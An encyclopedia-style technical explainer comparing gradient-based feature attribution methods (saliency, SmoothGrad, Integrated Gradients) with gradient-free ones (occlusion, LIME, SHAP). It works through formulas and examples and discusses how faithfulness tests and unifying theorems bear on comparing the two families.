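# Comparing gradient-based explainers fairly with gradient-free explainers such as LIME and SHAP

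## What are the two families of explainer, and how are they scored?

Feature attribution is a branch of explainable AI that explains a machine-learning model's outputs one at a time. A model takes an input made of many features (the pixels of an image, the words of a review, the columns of a loan application) and returns a number, such as the probability that the image shows a goldfish. An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it mattered to that number. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

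An explainer is a procedure that computes attributions, and most explainers belong to one of two families. Gradient-based explainers use derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. Gradient-free explainers alter the input and compute attributions from the resulting outputs, without using the model's internals. The tests that score explainers rely on the same two operations, differentiating the model and altering its input, so a test can have more in common with one family than with the other. This makes it difficult to choose between the families by running both through one test.

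Here $f$ is the output under study, usually the score of one class, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$, relative to a second input $x'$ that represents the absence of the features. They use a second input because people assign blame to a cause by imagining the case without it. Each entry of $x'$ is a reference value, such as black for a pixel or the column average for a value in a table. Reference values are explicit in some explainers and implicit in the formula of others, and the simplest explainer has none.

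### Explainers that use gradients

The simplest is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the output is $w \cdot x + b$ and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

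$$a_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A single backward pass through the network yields the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues score each pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. These scores measure local sensitivity, meaning how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly.

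Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. It therefore uses a local slope to estimate a removal effect, the amount by which the output changes when a reference value replaces a feature. The estimate is exact for a linear model. Because the implicit reference value is zero, the heatmap can never highlight a feature whose value is 0, however much the classifier relies on it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a black ball on a white background, where black is encoded as 0.

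SmoothGrad itself is a remedy for noise. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a segment so short that both ends looked the same to a person, and the derivatives for a single pixel still fluctuated sharply. They concluded that the gradient at one exact point means less than an average over its surroundings. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

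SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps when the noise level was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and using more than about 50 samples changed little. The original method averages signed gradients, but the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes absolute values before averaging. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, while the absolute version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Two papers that report results for "SmoothGrad" may therefore have tested different explainers.

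None of this helps when the gradient is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient gives the only feature no credit at all, although the output there is 1 and at the reference value 0 it is 0. Their own explainer, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

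$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature the full score of 1. This happens because the attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 per cent, and they advise checking the total against $f(x) - f(x')$.

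They also argued that a short list of desirable properties singles out Integrated Gradients. However, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point to published counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and give four corrected versions that hold within a particular class of methods.

### Explainers that only query the model

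Occlusion is the most direct member of the gradient-free family. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one portion of an image after another and tracked the classifier's output. The score of a patch $p$ is its removal effect with everything else left in place:

$$a_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ at its reference value})$$

Covering one patch at a time misses cases in which either of two patches is enough for the model's prediction, because the other stays visible. LIME and SHAP both remove features in combination.

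LIME is the work of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For an image, it first cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that it treats as one feature each. A string of ones and zeros $z'$ then describes an altered image $z$, where 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 greys it out. LIME proceeds in three steps:

1. Sample many strings $z'$ at random, and query the model on the image $z$ that each one describes.
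2. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
3. Fit a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that minimises $\sum \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, while limiting how many coefficients may differ from zero.

The coefficients $w$ are the attribution. For text, words take the place of superpixels.

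For tabular data, LIME defines a feature's absence differently, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in detail in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME divides each column into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data, and draws new rows by picking a random bin for each column and then a value within it. A feature counts as present if its new value falls in the same bin as the original and absent if it falls anywhere else in the range, so there is no single reference value. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the model's partial derivatives, so an explainer without access to gradients can still provide information about them. They also showed that poorly chosen settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

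SHAP borrows its scores from game theory. Here the name means KernelSHAP, the version that needs only queries, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Out of $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

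The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front averages that change over every order in which the features could arrive one by one. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, which soon rules out direct calculation. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression of LIME's kind gives the same values, provided it has no penalty on the coefficients and each on/off string with $s$ features switched on gets the weight

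$$\frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M - s)}$$

With four features, SHAP gives a weight of 1/4 to strings that keep one or three of them, and 1/8 to strings that keep two. It thus gives almost-empty inputs as much weight as almost-complete ones, while LIME gives the most weight to inputs near the original. The empty and full strings get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs on those two inputs. In practice, SHAP fits the regression to a sample of strings.

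Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so each absent feature needs a substitute value. Lundberg and Lee define the output in this case as the expected output given the features that are present. They approximate it by averaging the output over values of the missing features from the data, treating the features as independent, or simplify further by replacing each missing feature with its average value.

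To compare the formulas, take $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with reference values of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use this case to contrast Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, and the other rows follow from the definitions above.

| Explainer | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | Derivatives |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | Derivatives |
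| SmoothGrad, little noise | about 1 | about 0 | Derivatives |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | Derivatives, reference values |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | Queries, reference values |
| LIME | ½ to 1 | same as $x_1$ | Queries, a rule for absence |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ | Queries, reference values |

The LIME row uses a linear model with a constant term, as Garreau and von Luxburg do. It assumes that the model is fitted to all four on/off combinations without a penalty, and that each removal shrinks a combination's weight by the same factor. That factor determines where between ½ and 1 the two equal scores fall. Because $x_1$ is the smaller number, a slight change to $x_2$ doesn't affect the output, but setting $x_2$ to zero reduces the output to zero. Every row is calculated correctly, yet the two families score $x_2$ differently, which suggests that they measure different things.

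### What each family needs, and where the line blurs

A gradient-based explainer needs a differentiable model and the means to run a backward pass through it. A random forest has no useful gradient because its output jumps at thresholds and is flat everywhere else. Even when a model is differentiable, users may not have access to its gradients. For *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) interviewed a computational biologist whose field uses proprietary models through a web page that accepts data and returns only predictions. Gradient-free explainers work in both situations. The two families can therefore be compared directly only on differentiable models with accessible gradients, and the results do not necessarily apply to models that only gradient-free explainers can explain.

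Some explainers sit awkwardly in this scheme. GradientSHAP has SHAP in its name but is a form of Integrated Gradients, averaged over many reference inputs $x'$ from the data:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a random position between 0 and 1 on the line from $x'$ to $x$. GradientSHAP needs derivatives, so it belongs to the gradient-based family. A result for "SHAP" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which variant it used.

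Grad-CAM, a popular explainer for image networks, also takes derivatives, but with respect to an inner layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A_k$ of the last convolutional layer, uses the averages $\omega_k$ as weights, and keeps the positive part of $\sum_k \omega_k A_k$ (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). The result is a coarse map of regions, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. Grad-CAM falls outside the gradient-based family if the definition strictly requires derivatives with respect to the input, but for practical purposes it belongs there because it needs gradients and access to the network's internals.

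Optimised masks are the hardest explainers to assign to either family. Fong and Vedaldi's method, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, looks for a mask $m$ that removes a fraction $m_i$ of each feature, so that the output falls as far as possible while the mask stays small. In outline, it minimises $f(x \text{ after removal}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$, plus a term that keeps the mask smooth. The method measures the effect of removing features, as occlusion does, but finds the best mask by gradient descent through the model. Tests can combine the two families in the same way.

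### Why scoring is hard

The true importance of each feature in a trained network is rarely known, so an explainer's scores usually can't be compared with correct ones. Wang and colleagues note that the problem is underdetermined, because one prediction must be divided among $d$ unknown scores and infinitely many sets of scores add up correctly. Experiments don't easily settle the question either. If removing a feature lowers the output, the feature may have mattered, or the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving explainer, so they turned to axioms.

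Human judgement is a poor substitute for the true importance of each part of the input, which is unknown. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. An explainer that correctly highlights the road scores worse if it is compared with a box that a person drew around the car. That comparison measures plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to people. Comparing the two families requires a separate measure, faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model does. Every test of faithfulness substitutes something measurable for true importance, and different substitutes give different results. Boggust and colleagues observe that explainers commonly pass some faithfulness tests and fail others.

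### Four kinds of test

The first kind of score measures agreement with a reference answer. The tester takes feature scores, or a set of important features, from a source treated as correct and checks how closely each attribution matches them. The source might be the coefficients of a model simple enough to read, a shortcut the tester planted in the training data, or the gradient of the model under study.

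Deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the commonly used versions in the paper that introduced RISE, their gradient-free explainer, which averages random masks weighted by the model's output on each masked image. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, highest-ranked first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an image without detail and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

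For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because sharp-edged shapes on a plain canvas can mislead the classifier (an oval patch may pass for a balloon). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced another gradient-free explainer, points out that deletion begins near the real image and favours attributions that pick out a few regions sharply, while insertion begins far from it and favours more diffuse ones. On the paper's benchmarks, RISE did well at insertion and the paper's own method clearly did best at deletion. Related tests compare the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues devised one, called Sensitivity-n, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based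 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They applied it to four gradient-based explainers and a simple perturbation-based one, an early use of the same test on both families.

A third approach is to attack the features that an explainer ranks highest. The tester holds all other features fixed and searches for the smallest change to the chosen ones that alters the model's decision. If a tiny change alters it, the explainer has found features that the decision depends on. The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient in the direction that most weakens the current decision, then moves the result back within the permitted range.

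Stability tests leave the model's decision alone and examine the attribution. Writing $a(x)$ for the attribution at $x$, a common measure is the largest change in it within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|a(y) - a(x)\|$$

A smaller stability score is better, on the view that near-identical inputs should get near-identical explanations. An explainer that returned the same list for every input would score perfectly, so stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

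### Gradients as the standard and gradients as the search

A test of explainers can use gradients in two ways, which people often confuse when they complain that a test "uses gradients". The first is as the standard of correctness. The tester computes the model's derivatives, treats the features with the largest derivatives as the important ones, and scores each explainer by how closely it agrees. The second is as a search method, where the standard is some other quantity, such as the size of the smallest change that flips a decision, and the tester follows gradients only to find it.

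Using the gradient as the standard defines importance as local sensitivity. In the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the correct answer becomes (1, 0), and SHAP scores lower for giving half the credit to $x_2$, even though removing $x_2$ destroys the output. Only a different standard could change this result, not more samples, because SHAP has already computed its own quantity exactly.

When the gradient is used only to search for the smallest change that flips the decision, the size of that change doesn't depend on the gradient, and any perfect search would return the same number. Bias comes from imperfect search. PGD can only overestimate the smallest change, since any change it finds does flip the decision but it may miss a smaller one. The ranking stays the same if PGD overestimates equally for every explainer's features, but if it fails more often on the features that one family tends to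 choose, for instance because the gradient there is close to zero, that family looks worse than it is. A tester can reduce this error without changing what is measured, by starting the search from many points or adding a second search that uses only queries.

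## Do the two families answer the same question about a model?

For the model $f(x) = 5x_1 + x_2$ at the input $x = (0.2, 4)$, with zero as the reference value of both features, the gradient is (5, 1), which ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input, occlusion and SHAP all give (1, 4), which ranks $x_2$ first. Each attribution is correct by its own definition, and because the model is linear, gradient noise and sampling error can't explain the difference.

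A different test supports each ranking. Adding 0.1 to $x_1$ raises the output by 0.5, while adding 0.1 to $x_2$ raises it by only 0.1, so a test of local sensitivity supports the plain gradient. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 4, so a test of removal effects supports the other three explainers.

Whether two nudges are equal depends on the units. Suppose $x_1$ is a length of 0.2 metres and someone converts it to centimetres. Its value becomes 20, its coefficient becomes 0.05, and the gradient becomes (0.05, 1), which now ranks $x_2$ first. The removal effects stay at (1, 4). If the tester instead nudges each feature by 1 per cent of its value, the output changes by 0.01 and 0.04, which gives the same ranking as removal. This problem rarely arises for images because pixels share one scale, but in a table that mixes ages with incomes, the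 gradient's ranking depends on how the analyst scaled the columns.

Ancona and colleagues give an example where both rankings are useful. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and the investor has put in \$100,000 and \$1,000. To decide where to put the next dollar, the investor needs the derivatives, which favour the second investment almost tenfold. To see where the predicted capital comes from, the investor needs the products of each derivative and the amount invested, \$105,000 and \$10,000, which favour the first. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives local attributions and the products global attributions, and say that people usually want the global kind from an explanation.

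Explainers often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Differences in what the explainers measure could account for some of that disagreement, but determining how much requires a description that covers both families.

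### Eight explainers as one fitting procedure

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, provide such a description. They show that eight explainers carry out the same procedure with different settings. The procedure, local function approximation, fits a simple model $g$ to the complicated model $f$ around the input and reports the weights of $g$ as the attribution:

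$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models, which for all eight explainers means linear ones. The random noise $\xi$ is added to $x$ or multiplied by it to give an altered input $x_\xi$. The noise distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs on which $g$ should match $f$, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The LIME paper had already presented its method as an approximation of this kind, and Han and colleagues extended the idea to gradient-based explainers.

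To do so they needed a loss that compares slopes instead of outputs, which they call gradient matching:

$$\ell_{gm} = \big\| \nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g \big\|^2$$

If the slopes of $f$ and $g$ agree throughout a connected neighbourhood, the two functions differ there by at most a constant, so matching slopes leaves only the intercept undetermined. SmoothGrad is the case where the noise is additive, so $x_\xi = x + \xi$, and $g$ is linear, with the same slope $w$ everywhere. The best $w$ minimises the average squared distance to the gradients $\nabla f(x + \xi)$, so it is their mean, which is SmoothGrad's attribution. As the noise shrinks towards zero, this mean approaches the plain gradient.

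For Integrated Gradients, the noise is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole input towards zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the factor on feature $i$ is $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Averaging this derivative along the line from zero to the input gives Integrated Gradients with a reference value of zero. Keeping the factor close to 1 gives gradient times input.

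The explainers that switch features on and off use squared error. LIME and SHAP fit the description almost by definition, since both already run a weighted regression. Occlusion needs an adjustment, because $g$ has to match the change in the output rather than the output itself. The eighth explainer, C-LIME, is a form of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to continuous features instead of switching them off.

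The table gives the settings and the scores each explainer produces in the opening example. The LIME row assumes on/off features and no penalty on the weights.

| Explainer | Needs gradients? | Neighbourhood | Loss | Scores for $5x_1 + x_2$ at (0.2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Gaussian noise added, shrinking to zero | Gradient matching | (5, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | Gaussian noise added | Gradient matching | (5, 1) |
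| C-LIME | No | Gaussian noise added | Squared error | (5, 1) |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradient matching | (1, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | (1, 4) |
| Occlusion | No | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error on the change | (1, 4) |
| LIME | No | Random sets of features set to zero, near-complete inputs weighted most | Squared error | (1, 4) |
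| SHAP | No | Random sets of features set to zero, Shapley weights | Squared error | (1, 4) |

Explainers from the two families can produce scores that agree. Scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which need derivatives, agree with those from SHAP, and scores from C-LIME, which only queries the model, agree with those from SmoothGrad. A user can therefore tell from an explainer's family what access to the model it requires, but not what it measures.

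In this example, the explainers divide by whether they use additive or multiplicative noise. With multiplicative noise, the input to $g$ is the switch $\xi$, so its weight is the effect of moving the switch from 0 to 1, which restores the whole feature. With additive noise, the weight is the effect per unit of the feature. Han and colleagues point out that the factor $x_i$ disappears if $g$ takes the altered input $x_\xi$ instead of the switch. That change would turn (1, 4) into (5, 1) for every explainer in the lower part of the table.

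*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from axioms. It considers attributions that satisfy sensitivity and linearity and add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference. Any such attribution equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for a linear model. This helps explain why Integrated Gradients agrees with SHAP here even though they compute their scores so differently.

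On curved models the five explainers that agreed on (1, 4) can diverge. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion, with zero as its reference value, is also an average of gradients:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } \alpha x_i\big)\, d\alpha$$

Occlusion changes one feature and holds the others fixed, while Integrated Gradients changes all of them together, so they scored $x_2$ differently in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3). With $x_1$ held at 1, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 3 increases the output from 0 to 1 during the first third of the change and then has no further effect, so occlusion gives $x_2$ a score of 1. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ everywhere after the start, so Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of 0.

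The framework also leaves out some common explainers, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. It excludes versions of the gradient that discard the sign, such as the original saliency map, which takes absolute values, because weights that are never negative cannot reproduce a negative slope. The LIME in the table above also differs from LIME's default version for tabular data, which sorts values into bins.

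### The same result from the side of testing

Three years earlier, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had reached a closely related result while designing a test. Their infidelity score checks whether an attribution $a$ predicts what happens when the tester subtracts a change $I$ from the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot a - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

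Yeh and colleagues worked out which attribution gets the lowest, and therefore best, score for different choices of $I$. If $I$ is a tiny change to one feature, the best attribution approaches the gradient. If $I$ sets one feature to zero, the best attribution multiplied by the input is occlusion. If $I$ sets random groups of features to zero with SHAP's weights, the best attribution multiplied by the input is the Shapley value. The tester's choice of $I$ therefore determines which explainer can get the best score.

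The multiplication by the input matters in practice. In the opening example, putting SHAP's scores of (1, 4) straight into the formula predicts that zeroing $x_1$ lowers the output by $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ and zeroing $x_2$ lowers it by 16. The true drops are 1 and 4. Dividing each score by its input gives (5, 1), which predicts both drops correctly. A tester who skips this division penalises SHAP for its units. Yeh and colleagues draw the same distinction as Ancona and colleagues between local and global attributions and conclude that the two kinds should be compared separately.

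### Why no single explanation fits everywhere

Han and colleagues turned the dependence on the neighbourhood into a theorem, which they named after the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory. It uses the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

According to the theorem, if an explanation $g^*$ matches $f$ closely in one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

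The proof constructs that neighbourhood by taking the straight line from $x$ to the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. The largest error on this line is therefore the largest error of $g^*$ anywhere, which is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), the plain gradient corresponds to the linear model $g^*(x) = x_1$, which is exact wherever $x_1$ is the smaller number. If both features range from 0 to 5, its largest error is at (5, 0), where $g^*$ gives 5 and the true output is 0. The line from (1, 3) to (5, 0) is therefore a neighbourhood in which this explanation fails.

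When $f$ belongs to the class of simple models, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. The opening example is such a case, so the theorem cannot explain the conflict between (5, 1) and (1, 4). Explainers can therefore disagree for two separate reasons. One may report a rate per unit and another a total contribution, which happens even for linear models. On a curved model, they may also fit different regions.

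The theorem concerns the single worst point in a neighbourhood, and the line that leads there may pass through inputs that no user will ever encounter. It also doesn't compare two explainers, so one could beat another in every neighbourhood that matters to a user without contradicting the theorem. The proof doesn't use the assumption that $g^*$ matches $f$ well somewhere, so it shows only that a simple model cannot match a complex one everywhere.

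### What the experiments found

Han and colleagues tested their account on two tables of continuous data. The first has 2,938 World Health Organization records on countries' health, population and economy, with 20 features used to predict life expectancy. The second has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features used to predict whether the applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. For each table, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each. They explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points and gave each sampling explainer 1,000 altered inputs per point.

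One experiment tested whether explainers recover the weights of a simple model whose weights can be read directly. For the linear regression on life expectancy, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient returned the model's weights, while LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input returned the weights multiplied by the input. The results divided similarly for the logistic regression on the credit data.

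Han and colleagues treat the recovery of such a model as a guiding principle. They recommend SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and C-LIME for continuous data, and LIME, SHAP and occlusion for features that are either on or off. One of their arguments holds no matter which quantity the user wants. If the model is $\sin(w x)$ and $wx$ equals $\pi$, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or set to zero, so an explainer that only switches features on and off can't detect that the model uses it. But the guiding principle favours local sensitivity. Someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed would consider (1, 4) the right answer for the opening example, and Ancona and colleagues took roughly that position.

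In the other experiment, Han and colleagues took the $k$ features that an explainer ranked lowest for each test point and either replaced them with zero or added Gaussian noise to them. They recorded the absolute change in the prediction, averaging over repeated draws when they added noise. If the explainer has correctly identified unimportant features, the prediction should barely change. They also ran the test on the highest-ranked features, where a larger change is better.

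For the three-layer network on life expectancy, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did better than SmoothGrad and the plain gradient when features were replaced with zero. Changing only the alteration, from zero to Gaussian noise, reversed that order. Both groups included gradient-based explainers. Han and colleagues found consistent results on both datasets, for all the models, and for both low-ranked and high-ranked features.

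They present this as an illustration of the no free lunch theorem, but the pattern also appears for the linear regression, where the theorem rules nothing out. The linear case has a simpler explanation. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $|w_i x_i|$, while adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to it changes the output by about $0.8\,\sigma |w_i|$ on average. In the opening example, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the output by about 0.4 through $x_1$ and 0.08 through $x_2$, which matches the gradient's ranking. Setting the features to zero changes it by 1 and 4, which reverses the ranking.

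The networks may also have been close to linear, since on the credit data they reached a test accuracy of 0.75, against 0.74 for logistic regression. The experiment is good evidence that the type of alteration can determine which explainer does better. It provides much less evidence about large image or language models, where the gradient at a point may differ greatly from the average slope over a wider region.

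### A gradient-based and a gradient-free explainer that agree

The table's entry for C-LIME is based on a proof in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021). C-LIME draws altered inputs $a$ from a Gaussian distribution centred on $x$, queries the model on each and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. Unlike LIME, it weights all samples equally (the Gaussian already places most of them near $x$) and does not penalise the coefficients.

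Agarwal and colleagues proved that if SmoothGrad and C-LIME use the same Gaussian, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, their expected attributions are identical:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

The left side of the theorem is SmoothGrad, the average gradient, and the right side is C-LIME, because the slope of a least-squares fit is the covariance between input and output divided by the variance of the input. The two are equal by Stein's lemma for Gaussian variables, which in one dimension is $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[f'(a)]$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the theorem.

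For example, when $f(a) = a^3$, $x = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the derivative is $3a^2$, so the plain gradient at $x$ is 3. SmoothGrad averages the derivative over the Gaussian, which gives $3(1 + 1) = 6$. The covariance between $a$ and $a^3$ is also 6, and the variance of $a$ is 1, so a regression on queries alone has a slope of 6. The gradient-free explainer agrees exactly with SmoothGrad here, while the two gradient-based explainers differ by a factor of two.

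C-LIME and SmoothGrad are equal on average, but their attributions can differ when computed from a finite number of samples. Agarwal and colleagues measured this difference for small neural networks on simulated data and two real datasets, one of 10,503 Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy and one of 12,330 online shopping sessions. With about 100 altered inputs, the two explainers gave nearly the same attributions. SmoothGrad converged to its expected value with fewer samples than C-LIME. This is consistent with the theoretical bounds, in which the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of features for C-LIME but only with its logarithm for SmoothGrad. Access to gradients therefore reduces the number of queries needed here without changing the quantity being estimated.

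Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, read the theorem as evidence that the divide between the two approaches is, on average, not a meaningful way to distinguish explainers. That conclusion is broader than the proof supports, because the theorem covers only one pair of explainers, which includes neither default LIME nor SHAP.

It also requires a model without jumps, although Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function. For a model that steps from 0 to 1 at $a = 0$, with the Gaussian centred there and $\sigma = 1$, SmoothGrad gives 0 because the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, but the regression slope is about 0.4. Random forests consist entirely of such steps, so only C-LIME returns a useful attribution for them.

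### Is a neutral test still possible?

Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood, and that the best explanation for a named neighbourhood is the one fitted to it. Read strictly, this means that in any test that alters inputs, the explainer fitted to those alterations is bound to win. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers.

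Explainers are easier to compare when the user has a particular question. Suppose a bank wants to know how much each item in an application moved its score away from a reference applicant's. This is a question about removal, so if the plain gradient does badly on a removal test, it is the wrong tool for the bank. It would be misleading to judge explainers in general by that result, because a test favours explainers that answer the question it is built around. OpenXAI, for instance, is a benchmark that scores explainers against the coefficients of a logistic regression, which favours those that measure local sensitivity.

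Shanklin, Němeček and Biega develop this position most fully in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They take three published measures of faithfulness: infidelity, the model's loss of confidence when only the selected words remain, and its loss of confidence when those words are removed. For every pair, they construct a case in which the two measures rank the same explanations in opposite order. The choice of measure can therefore change which explanation ranks higher, but they argue that the setting can justify that choice.

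Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons. They reconstruct the test implicit in one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons, and find that the legal setting supports some of its choices and leaves others open. So a stated purpose narrows the range of acceptable tests but may not reduce it to one.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attribution can reveal if a model's output responds to slight changes in a feature. The gradient always can if the changes are small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing in the worst case, provided the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. With a single feature, the reason is that both methods must give it the score $f(x) - f(x')$, which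 does not constrain the slope at $x$.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks for each dataset and 20 test examples per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. They tested how well each attribution showed whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended much on the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but all five were comparable to guessing on images. On the tabular data, each family again had both an explainer that could beat guessing and one that stayed close to it. Bilodeau and colleagues add that once the task is precise, repeatedly querying the model on that task can beat many attributions, so a user with such a task may not need an attribution.

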